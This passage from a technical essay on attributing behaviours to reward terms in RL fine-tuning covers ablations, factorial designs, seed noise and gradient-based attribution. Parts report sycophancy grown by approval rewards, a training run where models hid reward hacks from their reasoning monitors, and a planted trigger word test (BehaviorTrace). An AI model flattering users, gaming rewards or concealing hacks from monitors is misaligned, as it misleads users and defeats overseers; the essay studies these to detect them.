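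The rest of the objective does little to prevent an increase in goblins. Doubling their rate on ordinary prompts from 0.03% to 0.06% adds only about 0.0001 to the KL divergence, which lowers the reward by 0.00001 points when β is 0.1. Another reward term could discourage goblins only in groups where one appears, which is about one in 200 groups of eight at a rate of 0.06%.

Developers therefore need to track a term's scores where it applies and, as OpenAI did, the behaviour on prompts where it doesn't. A library's standard curves don't show the behaviour on those prompts. In TRL, a reward function can return no score for prompts outside its scope, and Hugging Face notes that the trainer then ignores that function for those rollouts. On such prompts the term contributes nothing to any advantage, its share of the variance is zero, and there are no scores for the same-task comparison. Developers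 can still check the saved text to see whether a habit grew there at the same time as it grew under the reward. To find out whether it would have grown anyway, they need a second training run without the term.

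## Removing or reweighting a term and training again

Developers can test most directly whether a reward term caused a behaviour by removing the term, training a second model with the same prompts, reference policy and settings, and measuring the behaviour in both models. The difference reflects every way the term could have acted, including normalisation, its influence on early rollouts, and transfer to prompts where it never applied, which OpenAI suspected in the goblin case. But each comparison requires another training run, and two runs with identical rewards can also differ by chance.

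### Four designs

| Design | Runs for k terms | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one term at a time | k + 1 | What would change if the developers dropped this term? |
| Train on one term alone | k | Is this term enough to produce the behaviour? |
| Vary one weight in steps | One per weight | How does the behaviour respond to more or less of the term? |
| Switch every term on and off | 2ᵏ | How does each term's effect depend on the others? |

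With five terms, removing each in turn takes 6 runs, including one with the full reward, while trying every combination takes 32.

A term can be sufficient for a behaviour without being necessary, or necessary without being sufficient. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Goyal and colleagues trained models with response length as the only reward. This reproduced most of the improvement over supervised fine-tuning that learned reward models gave, so length was nearly sufficient for it. That run alone does not establish that the reward models worked by favouring length, because some other quality they favoured might have been sufficient too.

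Later runs on a single criterion have not always gone as well. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes training a search agent on a small budget. Training collapsed when the reward was only F1, a score for how closely an answer matches the reference answer, but not when the reward had several terms. Developers can conclude from such a collapse that the term could not sustain training by itself, but they learn little about what it contributes alongside others. Verma also found that the agent spammed tool calls when the reward lacked its behavioural terms. Because that comparison removes the terms as a group, it does not show which of them had prevented the spamming.

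Training with several different weights for a term gives more information than only removing it. In the three-response example, approval weights of 0, 0.5, 1 and 2 produce flattery in 43%, 55%, 67% and 85% of responses. This steady rise is harder to attribute to chance than a single difference between two runs. Real training runs can respond less smoothly; when Liu and colleagues lowered the weight of a length reward, little changed until it reached a quarter of its original value. The series should also include a weight of exactly zero, since Wang's prediction reward did as much damage at a coefficient of 0.01 as at 0.1.

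Reversing the sign of a term tests whether it influences learning. In *LocusRL*, Luan, Xin and colleagues (2026) trained Connect Four players with a reward for winning and, in some runs, a rule-based score for each move. They trained each version with three random seeds (the numbers that initialise a run's random choices) and tested each version in 180 games.

| Move score | Games won |
|---|---|
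| Reversed | 2.8% |
| Absent | 57.2% |
| Original sign | 46.7% |

The reversed score made the players much worse with every seed, so the learner was sensitive to the term. But the original score reduced the number of wins with two seeds and left it unchanged with the third. Someone who had compared only the reversed and original versions might have concluded that the move score improved results by 44 percentage points.

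### Interactions and masking

To measure how two terms combine, the developers need all four on-off combinations. Let M₁₁ be the frequency of the behaviour with both terms, M₁₀ and M₀₁ the frequencies with only the first or only the second, and M₀₀ the frequency with neither. The interaction is

M₁₁ − M₁₀ − M₀₁ + M₀₀

The interaction between two terms equals the first term's effect when the second is present, M₁₁ − M₀₁, minus its effect when the second is absent, M₁₀ − M₀₀. For approval and correctness in the three-response example, the interaction is the 0.011 that the Shapley value divided between them. It can be measured with a factorial experiment, which runs every combination of the terms.

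The size of the interaction depends on the scale. In this example, it is exactly zero in log-odds. An interaction reported in frequencies therefore needn't mean that the network combined the two criteria in a special way, so it is worth calculating the interaction on both scales.

When terms interact, removing them one at a time can miss a term's effect. In the earlier example with two graders that both rewarded flattery, removing either one changed little, but removing both would lower flattery by 0.498.

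A term can also mask the effect of another that pushes the behaviour in the opposite direction. Suppose half of the reference policy's responses flatter, a penalty subtracts 4 from the log-odds of flattery, and an approval term adds 1. With the penalty in place, approval raises flattery from 1.8% to 4.7%. Without the penalty, it raises flattery from 50% to 73%. Removing approval from the full reward therefore lowers flattery by only about 3 percentage points, and the developers may decide that the term is harmless. If they later weaken the penalty, flattery becomes much more common, even though they haven't changed the approval term.

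Masking can also develop during training. A term may matter only because it helps the model reach responses that another term can score. Once the model produces those responses reliably, removing the first term changes little, so an ablation that starts from a late checkpoint would miss a contribution that one starting from the reference policy would include.

### What stays the same when a term goes

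"Train without approval" can describe several different experiments. Removing a term usually makes the differences in total reward between responses smaller, so the policy stays closer to the reference policy unless the developers adjust something else. The next table compares several ways to remove approval from the three-response example. All figures are for the exact optimum.

| Held fixed | Setting for correctness | Flattery | Correct responses | KL divergence |
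|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | Weight 1, β = 1 | 0.670 | 0.868 | 0.122 |
| β and the other weight | Weight 1, β = 1 | 0.428 | 0.916 | 0.051 |
| Standard deviation of the reward under the reference policy | Weight 1.15, β = 1 | 0.421 | 0.926 | 0.062 |
| KL divergence from the reference policy | Weight 1, β = 0.51 | 0.396 | 0.966 | 0.122 |
| Sum of the weights | Weight 2, β = 1 | 0.395 | 0.967 | 0.124 |

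In every version, the estimated effect of approval is to increase flattery, by between 0.242 and 0.275. The estimates for correctness differ much more. Removing approval raises the share of correct responses by 0.048 if β and the other weight stay fixed, and by 0.099 if the sum of the weights stays fixed. About half of the larger increase comes from the extra weight on correctness.

Keeping β and the other weights fixed shows what would happen if developers simply deleted the term. Matching the KL divergence instead tests whether the term produces more of the behaviour than the remaining terms do when they move the model equally far from the reference model. GRPO divides the reward by its standard deviation, which changes when a term is removed, so leaving the configuration alone doesn't hold the effective weights fixed. One control is to replace the term with random scores of the same variance,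 as Wang did with the prediction reward. A run without a KL penalty has no β to hold fixed, so developers have to choose between matching the number of steps and matching the measured divergence.

In *TRACE*, Sun, Shi and He (2026) trained an agent to find out why a simulated advertising campaign had changed. The agent had to name the cause and, for some causes, the affected segment, such as mobile users in the United States. The initial reward gave partial credit for an incomplete segment. The researchers then added a bonus for a fully correct answer and trained again from the same supervised checkpoint.

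| Training | All episodes | Segments with two attributes | Nothing wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised checkpoint | 0.637 | 0.04 | 0.76 |
| Partial credit | 0.596 | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| Partial credit and bonus | 0.757 | 0.27 | 0.49 |
| Partial credit, bonus and KL penalty | 0.724 | 0.16 | 0.30 |

The bonus raised overall accuracy but made the agent worse at recognising campaigns in which there was nothing to find. But the weights had to sum to one, so the bonus's weight of 0.30 had to come from the other terms. The agent received the bonus if and only if its partial-credit score was perfect, so adding the bonus changed how much reward an incomplete answer earned. An agent that named the right cause but only one of two attributes earned a total of 0.54 out of 1, whereas it would have earned 0.76 if the bonus's weight had gone to partial credit.

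In the last row of the table, accuracy on campaigns without a problem fell from 0.49 to 0.30 with the KL penalty. This is odd because the penalty kept the policy near the supervised checkpoint, which had recognised 76% of those campaigns, so one would expect accuracy to move back towards 0.76. The test set had only 20 such episodes, so each counts for 5 percentage points, and chance may explain part of the fall. The small sample is also a reason not to read too much into the earlier fall from 0.64 to 0.49 that followed the bonus.

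### Five terms, removed one at a time

*Synthesize and Reward*, mentioned earlier for its ablation, covers models that use software tools over several steps. Its reward has five terms, with these nominal weights:

- Validity (0.5) scores whether each call has the right form and runs without error.
- Coverage (0.5) is the share of the required steps that the model completes in the right order.
- Tool names (0.2) is the share of calls that use a tool from the reference solution.
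- Efficiency (0.15) is a penalty for calls beyond a budget, which is one and a half times the number in the reference solution.
- Argument values (0.1) scores whether the values passed to each tool match the reference.

The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for 350 steps with the full reward, then again with each term set to zero in turn. They tested the models on function calling (BFCL Multi-Turn), customer-service conversations with a simulated user (τ²-bench) and separate tool-use skills (T-Eval).

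| Reward | BFCL Multi-Turn | τ²-bench | T-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.8 | 25.0 | 76.7 |
| All five terms | 29.0 | 28.6 | 78.2 |
| Without validity | 23.8 | 30.7 | 74.8 |
| Without coverage | 26.6 | 29.0 | 76.7 |
| Without tool names | 23.0 | 27.8 | 75.8 |
| Without efficiency | 25.0 | 28.5 | 76.5 |
| Without argument values | 30.6 | 24.5 | 77.6 |
| Efficiency without spare calls | 22.4 | 25.5 | 78.6 |

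Dropping the argument term lowered the τ²-bench score by 4.2 points but raised the BFCL score by 1.6. The researchers suggest that without the term the model went back to making calls more aggressively. Dropping the validity term lowered the BFCL score by 5.2 points and raised the τ²-bench score by 2.1. Whether a term helped therefore depends on the test, so a claim such as "the argument term improves tool use" has to be tied to a specific test.

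The nominal weights were a poor guide here as well. The tool-name term had less than half the weight of the coverage term, but removing it lowered the BFCL score by 6.0 points, compared with 2.4 for removing coverage. The researchers added the tool-name term because models in pilot runs learned to write valid calls well before they reliably chose the right tools, which left the coverage term with too little to reward. Some of the tool-name term's effect may therefore have come through coverage, as in the masking that develops during training.

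If the terms had contributed independently, the losses from removing each one would add up to the total gain from training. On BFCL the losses add up to 16.0 points, while training raised the score by 10.2. On T-Eval they add up to 9.5 points, while training raised the score by 1.5, and training with one term removed left the model below its original score in three of the five cases. Either the terms depend on one another a great deal or chance accounts for much of the differences. Removing terms one at a time can't distinguish between these explanations.

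The last row of the table shows the effect of changing a term instead of removing it. This run sets the efficiency budget to exactly the number of calls in the reference solution, so the reward penalizes any extra call, even one that gathers useful information. On BFCL and τ²-bench, the model did worse with this budget than with no efficiency term. Removing a term therefore does not predict what a stricter version of it would do.

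Removing the coverage term is also ambiguous, because the argument term scores only the calls that the coverage rule has matched to a step in the reference solution. Setting the coverage weight to zero does not remove this matching, so the run "without coverage" still uses part of the coverage criterion.

*Synthesize and Reward* reports no repeated runs, but another of its experiments gives a rough idea of how far to trust these differences. The researchers trained the same 4-billion-parameter model again with the full reward, using training conversations written by a different language model. The BFCL score fell by 6.4 points, T-Eval fell by 1.4 and τ²-bench rose by 0.4, which they describe as within noise. If a 6.4-point change on BFCL is noise, so is every change on that benchmark from removing a single term. The 4.2-point loss on τ²-bench without the argument term looks more reliable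 by this standard, but it comes from only one run.

### How many runs are enough

Two runs with the same reward but different seeds get the prompts in a different order and sample different rollouts. Early differences can grow because each update changes the later rollouts. Zanolini and Le (2026) give a simple example of the consequences in *Who Moved the Frontier?*, a study of contests where people submit improvements to a shared piece of code. They tested a rule that accepts a change if it scores better in a single run than the current version does in another. In their training runs of a small model, this rule accepted a renamed variable, which changes nothing, 8 times out of 20.

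Let s be the standard deviation of the measured behaviour between runs that differ only in their seed. With n runs for each reward, the standard error of a single term's effect is s√(2/n), because the effect is the difference between two averages. The standard error of an interaction is 2s/√n, because it combines four averages. If s is 4 percentage points, an effect measured from one run for each reward has a standard error of 5.7 points. Reducing this to 2 points takes 8 runs for each reward. Measuring an interaction with the same standard error takes 16 runs for each of the four combinations, or 64 in total.

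A factorial design needs fewer runs for the same precision. With five terms and one run for each of the 32 combinations, every term is present in 16 runs and absent from the other 16. The difference between the averages of these two groups has a standard error of 1.4 points when s is 4. Removing one term at a time would take 16 runs for each of six rewards, or 96 in total, to reach the same precision. The developers can also run only the 16 combinations with an odd number of terms, which include the full reward and each term alone. The standard error is then 2 points, and each term's average effect is confounded only with the interaction of all four other terms, which is often small.

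The factorial design is efficient, but it averages a term's effect across all combinations of the other terms, including many that nobody would use. If the interactions between terms are large, this average can be far from the effect of removing the term from the full reward. Developers who care only about that effect may do better to remove the term and retrain several times.

An evaluation with too few test questions can mislead. Verma mentions one whose ranking changed when it grew from 36 samples to 500. For a success rate of 50%, that increase reduces the standard error from 8.3 to 2.2 percentage points, which removes most of the uncertainty about how good a particular model is. Developers still need more training runs to find out whether the same reward would produce a similar model again.

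Luan and colleagues encountered both problems in another Connect Four experiment. They compared two learning systems, one conventional and one based on a Qwen language model. Each system trained with and without an extra reward, which consisted of a language model's stored ratings of moves. With three seeds, the players won the following numbers of games out of 180:

| System | Winning only | Winning and move ratings |
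|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 93 | 96 |
| Qwen | 75 | 65 |

The ratings appeared to help the conventional system by 1.7 percentage points and to hurt Qwen by 5.6, an interaction of −7.2. But the whole Qwen deficit came from ten losses in the first seed, which were in effect one observation because all ten games followed the same course. After 18 identical moves, both players could win immediately. The player trained without ratings did so, but the other repeatedly proposed a column that was already full, until the software chose a legal move for it, which lost the game.

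Luan and colleagues then trained with seven more seeds. The ratings helped Qwen with two seeds, hurt it with two and made no difference with three. The effects ranged from −17.2 to +16.7 percentage points and averaged −0.24. This spread is too wide to exclude a moderate effect in either direction, so the near-zero average does not show that the ratings had no effect.

Even without the problem of seeds, the original comparison couldn't have isolated an interaction between the ratings and the type of model, because the two systems also differed in their training data and update rules. The software found a stored rating for only 34% of the moves it looked up for the conventional system and 43% for Qwen. The term was therefore missing for most moves in the runs that were supposed to include it, and more often for the conventional system. Before interpreting an ablation, developers should check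 in their logs that the runs with the full reward actually received the term that the ablation removes.

### The GPT-4o update

According to OpenAI's account of the sycophantic GPT-4o update, the company often tests many small changes to training independently, then combines them into a single model and evaluates that model for launch. In the notation above, the separate tests compare M₁₀ and M₀₁ with M₀₀, and only the final evaluation covers M₁₁. If that evaluation doesn't measure the behaviour in question, an interaction between the changes can go unnoticed until users find it.

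That is close to what happened in April 2025. The tests before launch generally looked good, although some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. None of the evaluations used to decide on the launch tracked sycophancy. The company also tried the model on a small group of users, and in such trials it considers the same kind of clicks that the new feedback reward used. A model trained to earn approval would probably do well on that measure whether it had become more helpful or only more flattering.

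OpenAI completed the update on April 25 and began to withdraw it on April 28. The earlier version gave more balanced responses, so something in the update caused the problem. But returning to the old model removes the feedback reward along with all the other changes, so comparing the two versions can't separate their effects.

OpenAI's early assessment was that changes that had each looked beneficial may have caused the sycophancy in combination. This is plausible, but the company had no launch evaluation for sycophancy, so each change could have made the model a little more sycophantic without anyone noticing. Suppose 5% of responses were sycophantic at first and three changes each added 0.7 to the log-odds. Any one alone would raise the share to 9.6%, and all three together would raise it to 30%. Users would notice the combination much more than any single change, even though the effects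 on the log-odds are just additive.

The account also contains two mechanisms. The feedback reward directly favoured agreeable answers, and the changes weakened the primary reward, which had been restraining sycophancy. Normalisation could have caused the weakening. If the primary reward and a new, uncorrelated reward have the same standard deviation, their sum has a standard deviation 41% larger than that of the primary reward alone. Dividing by this larger value reduces the primary reward's effective weight by 29%. Even a random term with the same variance would have this effect. OpenAI does not say which algorithm it used or how it processed the rewards, so this explanation is unconfirmed.

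Retraining could separate these explanations. Four models, trained with the feedback reward, the other changes, both or neither, would show how much each contributed and whether they interacted. A fifth, trained with the feedback reward but with the primary reward restored to its former effective weight, would test whether sycophancy grew because the primary reward no longer held it in check. That would be the better explanation if sycophancy disappeared in the fifth model, while if it persisted, the better explanation would be that user feedback directly rewarded it. OpenAI reports no such runs. Its account is good evidence that the combined update caused the sycophancy, and it offers a reasonable hypothesis about why.

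### Training on written reasoning

Attributing a behaviour by retraining also requires measuring the behaviour itself, because a term can change the evidence that investigators rely on, such as the model's written reasoning, more than it changes what the model does.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives an example in a passage quoted by Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. To estimate the effect of training on a model's written reasoning, Google analysed an existing small training run that wasn't part of any production model. The behaviour in question was reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing the task as intended. Over the course of training:

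- Words related to hacking became 61% less frequent.
- Features of the solutions that are associated with hacking became 26% more frequent.
- The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

An investigator who looked only at the reasoning would have concluded that the model was hacking less, but features associated with hacks rose by 26% in the solutions. If the number of hacks grew by the same proportion, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. Hacks the model didn't mention would have risen from 11 to 46, and those it mentioned would have fallen from 89 to 80. That is a fall of only 10%, compared with the 61% fall in wording about hacks. Both figures can be right, since a model may mention a hack once instead of several times, or stop discussing hacks that it never carries out. But openly mentioned hacks could have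 fallen by 61% only if the total number of hacks fell by almost half, which is inconsistent with the increase seen in the solutions.

The figures compare the start of one run with its end, so this was not an ablation. Google also had a comparable run in which it hid the reasoning, and there the wording related to hacking stayed roughly constant. This supports Google's conclusion that direct pressure on the reasoning reduced the wording, although two runs can't rule out chance.

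The comparison is weaker evidence about hacking itself. Models often learn more ways to exploit a reward as training continues, so the 26% rise might have happened without any pressure on the reasoning. To attribute the rise to that pressure, Google would need to compare the two runs' solutions as well as their wording, and preferably repeat both runs with several seeds.

According to a passage from Google's report that thezvi quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*, the company avoids training directly against the monitors that read its models' reasoning, to keep that reasoning informative. The same concern applies in attribution to any reward term that scores a visible sign of a behaviour. If developers penalise apologies to reduce mistakes, the model may stop apologising but make just as many mistakes. An ablation of that term should therefore count mistakes by checking the answers with a method that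 played no part in the reward.

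## Splitting the training update by term and tracing it to rollouts

An investigator can measure what a reward term did by retraining without it, but every comparison requires another run. Analysing the updates from the original run takes less compute. In the simplest training algorithm, each update is a sum of one piece per reward term, so the investigator can estimate how far each piece moved the behaviour and add up each term's estimates over the run. The same method can divide an update among rollouts.

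### One gradient per term

The gradient of a quantity is the direction in which to change the model's parameters to increase that quantity fastest. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so the gradient of the training objective J is

∇J = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₙgₙ − βk

where gᵢ is the gradient of the policy's average score on term i, and k is the gradient of its KL divergence from the reference policy. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, prove the part of this formula that concerns the reward and use it to adjust the weights during training. They rewarded an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for accurate, concise and clear mathematics, calculated a gradient for each criterion, and moved weight towards the criteria whose gradients agreed most with the sum. The weight of conciseness soon fell from a third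 to about 0.2, and most of the difference went to accuracy. Separate gradients are therefore practical for a model of this size, although Lu and colleagues saved computation by using only the middle layers.

Let F be the frequency of the behaviour. An update with step size η changes F by about η(∇F · ∇J), where the dot product is positive if the two gradients point in similar directions. Term i contributes about

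η × wᵢ × (∇F · gᵢ)

and the KL penalty contributes −η × β × (∇F · k). Adding up a term's contributions over all steps gives its total, and if the steps are small, the totals sum to the overall change in F.

In the three-response example, we give the policy one adjustable number per response, its log-probability before normalisation. The table shows how the contributions to flattery, per unit of step size, change during training.

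| Stage | Approval | Correctness | KL penalty | Change in flattery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First step | +0.095 | −0.032 | 0 | +0.063 |
| At the optimum | +0.082 | −0.002 | −0.080 | 0 |

The KL penalty contributes nothing to the first step, because the policy still equals the reference policy. At the optimum, it exactly cancels the push from the reward. If the developers continued the run for another thousand steps of size 0.1, approval's total would grow by 8.2 and the KL penalty's would fall by 8.0, while flattery stayed at 0.670. A term's total therefore depends partly on how long the run lasted. The earlier calculation that increased both weights together avoids this problem because it compares optimal policies.

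The KL penalty pulls the policy back towards the reference policy, so it usually reduces behaviours that the reward has made more common and restores those that the reward has made rarer.

### Where the sum breaks down

To keep the split exact, Lu and colleagues had to leave the KL penalty out of the rewards and set the clipping limits so high that clipping almost never happened. In an ordinary run, an investigator can still split each recorded update by using the group's actual standard deviation and giving every clipped token a gradient of zero. But the standard deviation and which tokens are clipped depend on all the terms together, so subtracting one term's piece doesn't give the update that training without that term would have made.

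Most developers also use Adam or its variant AdamW, which divide each parameter's update by a running measure of the size of its recent gradients. Suppose two terms have gradients of 3 and 1 for some parameter. Adam's first step moves the parameter by the learning rate, η, whatever the size of the total gradient. A proportional split attributes 0.75η to the first term and 0.25η to the second, but removing either one would leave the step at η. Adam also averages gradients over time, so a term's gradient on one step continues to affect later updates.

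*How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares the predicted effects of leaving one training example out of one step with the results of actual retraining. For GPT-2 with a learning rate of 0.0001, predictions from a formula that assumed plain gradient steps had a rank correlation of 0.37 with the true effects, while a formula that followed AdamW's real updates reached 0.73. For a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, using the AdamW formula raised the correlation from 0.33 to 0.67 at the lowest learning rate tested, but only from 0.16 to 0.28 at the highest. The remaining error comes mainly from treating each step as linear, and it accumulates over the rest of the run. These experiments removed single examples from supervised training. Removing a whole reward term is a much larger change, so a linear approximation is likely to do worse.

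The KL part of the split depends on the code, so an investigator needs to calculate the KL gradient that the software used. A common estimate of the divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref) over sampled responses. If the developers add this estimate to the loss, the software holds the samples fixed and calculates the average of ∇log π, which has an expected value of zero because the probabilities sum to 1. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tried this with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Some runs became unstable, and the stable ones performed much like runs without a KL penalty. Subtracting the same estimate from the reward gives the correct gradient. Training is stable with the estimator that GRPO usually adds to the loss, but it follows the gradient of a different divergence. According to *Future-KL Regularized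 GRPO* (2026), all the common estimators are biased when the rollouts come from an older version of the policy.

The KL penalty also falls unevenly on different parts of a response. *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes writing a solution from deciding whether to accept it or try again. The advantage multiplies the gradients of both in the same way, whereas the KL penalty adds up a log-ratio for every token. A 300-token solution contributes 300 log-ratios, while the decision contributes one. The KL total can therefore be large simply because the text is long, although it also depends on the size of each log-ratio.

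Finally, each term changes the rollouts that the other terms later score. In the tool-use experiment with five reward terms, splitting the gradients would credit the coverage term with all its own progress, even if the tool-name term had made that progress possible. The split measures how much each term contributed to the updates made during training, but it can't show how training would have gone without that term.

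### Integrated gradients and Policy Attribution

Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues (2026), in *Why Summaries Turn Neutral*, apply the idea to models whose summaries became emotionally flat after fine-tuning. They trained Llama and Mistral models to summarise Reddit posts and news articles, using a learned reward and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the clipped algorithm on which GRPO is based. Three annotators compared 50 pairs of summaries and rated the expressiveness of the PPO models' summaries at 2.1 on average, compared with 3.4 for the supervised model's. To find the cause, Krasitskii and colleagues developed "Policy Attribution", which divides the effect on sentiment-bearing words among the reward, the KL penalty and clipping. They conclude that the KL penalty is the main cause, accounting for about 82% of the negative attribution.

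The method adapts integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, designed to divide a network's prediction among its input features, such as the pixels of an image. It needs a baseline x′ that represents the absence of the features, such as a black image. The calculation moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input x and gives feature i the share

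(xᵢ − xᵢ′) × (average of ∂F/∂xᵢ along the line)

Averaging along the line matters when the function levels off. Suppose F equals x up to 1 and then stays at 1, and the input is 2 with a baseline of 0. The gradient at 2 is zero, so using that gradient alone would give x no credit. Along the line the gradient averages 0.5, and 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the full change in F. The shares always sum to the difference between F at the input and F at the baseline, a property called completeness. The earlier calculation at the optimum, which increased both reward weights together, is the same method with the weights as features and zero weights as the baseline.

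The result depends on the path. If F is the smaller of two inputs that go from 0 to 1 and from 0 to 3, the straight-line path gives all the credit to the first input, while the Shapley value gives half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one answer over the other seems somewhat subjective.

### What the 82% measures

Krasitskii and colleagues report these shares for words that carry sentiment:

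| Component | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| KL penalty | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Clipping | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Each row sums to 1 and the negative column sums to 2.15, so 0.82 is the negative part of the KL penalty's own attribution. The penalty's share of all the suppression also depends on the sizes of the three components, which the paper does not give. If the sizes were equal, that share would be 0.82/2.15 = 38%. It would fall to 11% if the reward's attribution were ten times as large as each of the others, and rise to 86% if the KL penalty's were.

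The paper's experiments with different values of β are more informative. Sentiment variance measures how much sentiment scores differ between summaries, so a low value means most summaries are similarly neutral.

| Training | β | Sentiment variance |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | – | 0.210 |
| PPO | 0.05 | 0.184 |
| PPO | 0.10 | 0.121 |
| PPO | 0.20 | 0.073 |
| Direct Preference Optimization | 0.1 | 0.168 |
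| Direct Preference Optimization | 0.2 | 0.152 |
| Direct Preference Optimization | 0.5 | 0.141 |

With both methods, a stronger penalty moved sentiment further from that of the supervised model. It should have kept the model closer, because the supervised model was the reference policy. If β had no effect, both sets of three runs would fall in this order by chance about once in 36 times.

The trend may arise because sentiment variance doesn't follow the overall divergence. A stronger penalty could keep the policy closer to the reference in general while sentiment variance moved further away, much as flattery in the example by Shapira and colleagues rose at one value of β and fell at another. Each model's divergence would help test this, but the paper doesn't report it. Alternatively, the KL penalty may not have worked as intended, like the unstable versions that Shah and colleagues studied.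 That couldn't explain the trend under Direct Preference Optimization, which doesn't estimate a KL penalty from rollouts. In that method, the first updates are proportional to β, so a short run with a larger β might move further, although Adam would cancel much of the difference.

Krasitskii and colleagues also weakened the penalty on sentiment-bearing words only. A 30% reduction raised the variance from 0.121 to 0.158, and a 50% reduction raised it to 0.167. Together with the trend in β, this is reasonable evidence, and better evidence than the 82%, that a stronger penalty made the summaries more neutral in this set-up. But the KL penalty can't have started the drift, because without a reward, the policy that minimises the penalty is the supervised model itself. A run with β set to zero would show how much sentiment the reward removes on its own.

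### Whether the attribution formula is well defined

For a component c and a token t, Krasitskii and colleagues define the attribution as

A_c(t) = (θ − θ′) × (average of ∂L_c/∂log π(t) along the line from θ′ to θ)

where θ stands for the model's parameters and L_c is the component's loss. The paper leaves the baseline θ′ undefined, though it is presumably the supervised model. A more serious problem is that the formula mixes two variables. Integrated gradients multiplies the change in a variable by the gradient with respect to that same variable. Here the change is in billions of parameters and the gradient is with respect to one log-probability. The product is a list of billions of numbers instead of a score for the token, and completeness no longer applies.

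The simplest repair, replacing θ − θ′ with the change in log π(t), makes the attribution to the KL penalty equal the change in the token's log-probability. This is because the paper defines the KL component as log(π/π_ref) for the whole response, which is a sum over its tokens, so its derivative with respect to any token's log-probability is 1. The attribution would therefore be negative for every token that became less likely during training, even if the reward alone caused the drop.

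The paper also defines the reward component as minus the reward of the response. A finished text gets the same reward however likely it was, so this component's derivative is zero, yet the table reports positive and negative shares for it. PPO's clipped loss already contains the advantages, so treating clipping as a separate component alongside the reward counts the reward twice. An investigator could instead define the effect of clipping as the difference between the updates with and without it. The published shares must come from a calculation other than the printed formula, and we can't interpret the 82% without knowing which one.

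### From terms to rollouts

Influence methods estimate how a model would differ if it had been trained without a particular piece of data. A common one, TracIn, takes the dot product of a training example's gradient with the gradient of some target, multiplies it by the learning rate, and sums over saved checkpoints. This is the same sum as before, with examples in place of reward terms.

*Learning from the Right Rollouts* (Shu, Zhang and Hullman, 2026) applies it during PPO training. Its method, I-PPO, calculates a target gradient from a set of good human-written solutions. It discards every rollout whose gradient points away from this target and gives more weight to rollouts that match it closely. On grade-school mathematics, I-PPO raised the share of exactly correct answers by 5.7 to 12.6 percentage points over ordinary PPO across the five models tested. The scores evidently contain useful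 information. But the human-written solutions also guide every update through the filter, so the gain doesn't establish that the scores correctly estimate what the model learned from each rollout.

I-PPO accounts for a rollout's effect on only the next update, but a rollout can also affect later ones. *RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) separates two such effects. The optimisation effect is the change in how the model learns from the data it would have collected anyway, and the sampling effect is the change in which data it collects. In a simulated moon landing, some samples that looked harmful at the next update helped over a longer period.

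They compared their estimates with retraining on two simulated robots over two rounds of data collection. Including the sampling effect hardly changed the correlation with the retrained results, which was 0.192 with it and 0.191 without it for one robot, and 0.218 in both cases for the other. TracIn's correlations were 0.055 and 0.138. These results don't justify ignoring the sampling effect of a reward term, since a term can change the scores of every rollout over hundreds of rounds. Even the best correlations were only about 0.2, but in a language-model test, filtering with the simpler estimate still reduced toxic output more than three times as fast as ordinary training. A weak estimate can therefore be useful for choosing data without being reliable about any single rollout.

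### BehaviorTrace

Testing such methods directly requires a behaviour whose cause is known. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) planted one in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and released the test as BehaviorTrace. The planted behaviour was to answer prompts containing the made-up word "frobnitz" with another made-up word, "QZXBT". Nautiyal first fine-tuned the model on ten examples to start the habit, then trained it for 1,000 steps with GRPO. During the first 200 steps, a random half of the rollouts were eligible for an 8-point bonus if they contained QZXBT. An attribution method should identify the rollouts that received the bonus.

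There is good evidence that these rollouts mattered. When Nautiyal retrained the model without them in an earlier, closely matched set-up, the habit became 35, 15 and 30 percentage points less common across three seeds. Removing the same number of other rollouts had no effect.

Nautiyal then ranked all rollouts by how well their gradients matched the gradient of producing QZXBT. The table shows what share of the top-ranked rollouts had received the bonus.

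| Ranking | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best method with a target | 0.404 | 0.392 | 0.421 |
| Size of the gradient only | 0.422 | 0.396 | 0.385 |
| Chance | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.086 |

Doing four times better than chance is weak evidence of success here, because ranking by gradient size alone, which uses no information about QZXBT, did 4.2 to 4.5 times better than chance and beat the best targeted method with two of the three seeds. This run had no KL penalty, so only groups with differing rewards changed the model. The bonus created such differences, so the steps with large gradients tended to be those in which the bonus was active. The methods found when the model was learning, but not what taught it the habit. Among the steps that changed the model during the bonus period, every method was close to chance. That result was almost inevitable because all the rollouts in a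 step shared one recorded gradient.

Nautiyal therefore also calculated a separate gradient for each response, using new responses from the checkpoint at step 100. Each method's score was how often it ranked a response with QZXBT above one without it from the same group, where guessing gives 0.5. With seed 2, matching the gradient's direction scored 0.669, but fluency, the average log-probability of the response's tokens, scored 0.724. By step 100, 82–93% of responses contained the word, so a response without it was unusual for the model and tended to have a low probability. A method could therefore score well just by recognising typical responses.

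After Nautiyal adjusted for fluency, the results varied across the three seeds. The direction of the gradient scored 0.486, 0.624 and 0.629, and its size scored 0.726, 0.524 and 0.737. Sampling new responses from the same seed-1 model lowered the score for direction from 0.624 to 0.526, which is compatible with guessing. A single run, or even a single set of responses, could therefore have supported either conclusion.

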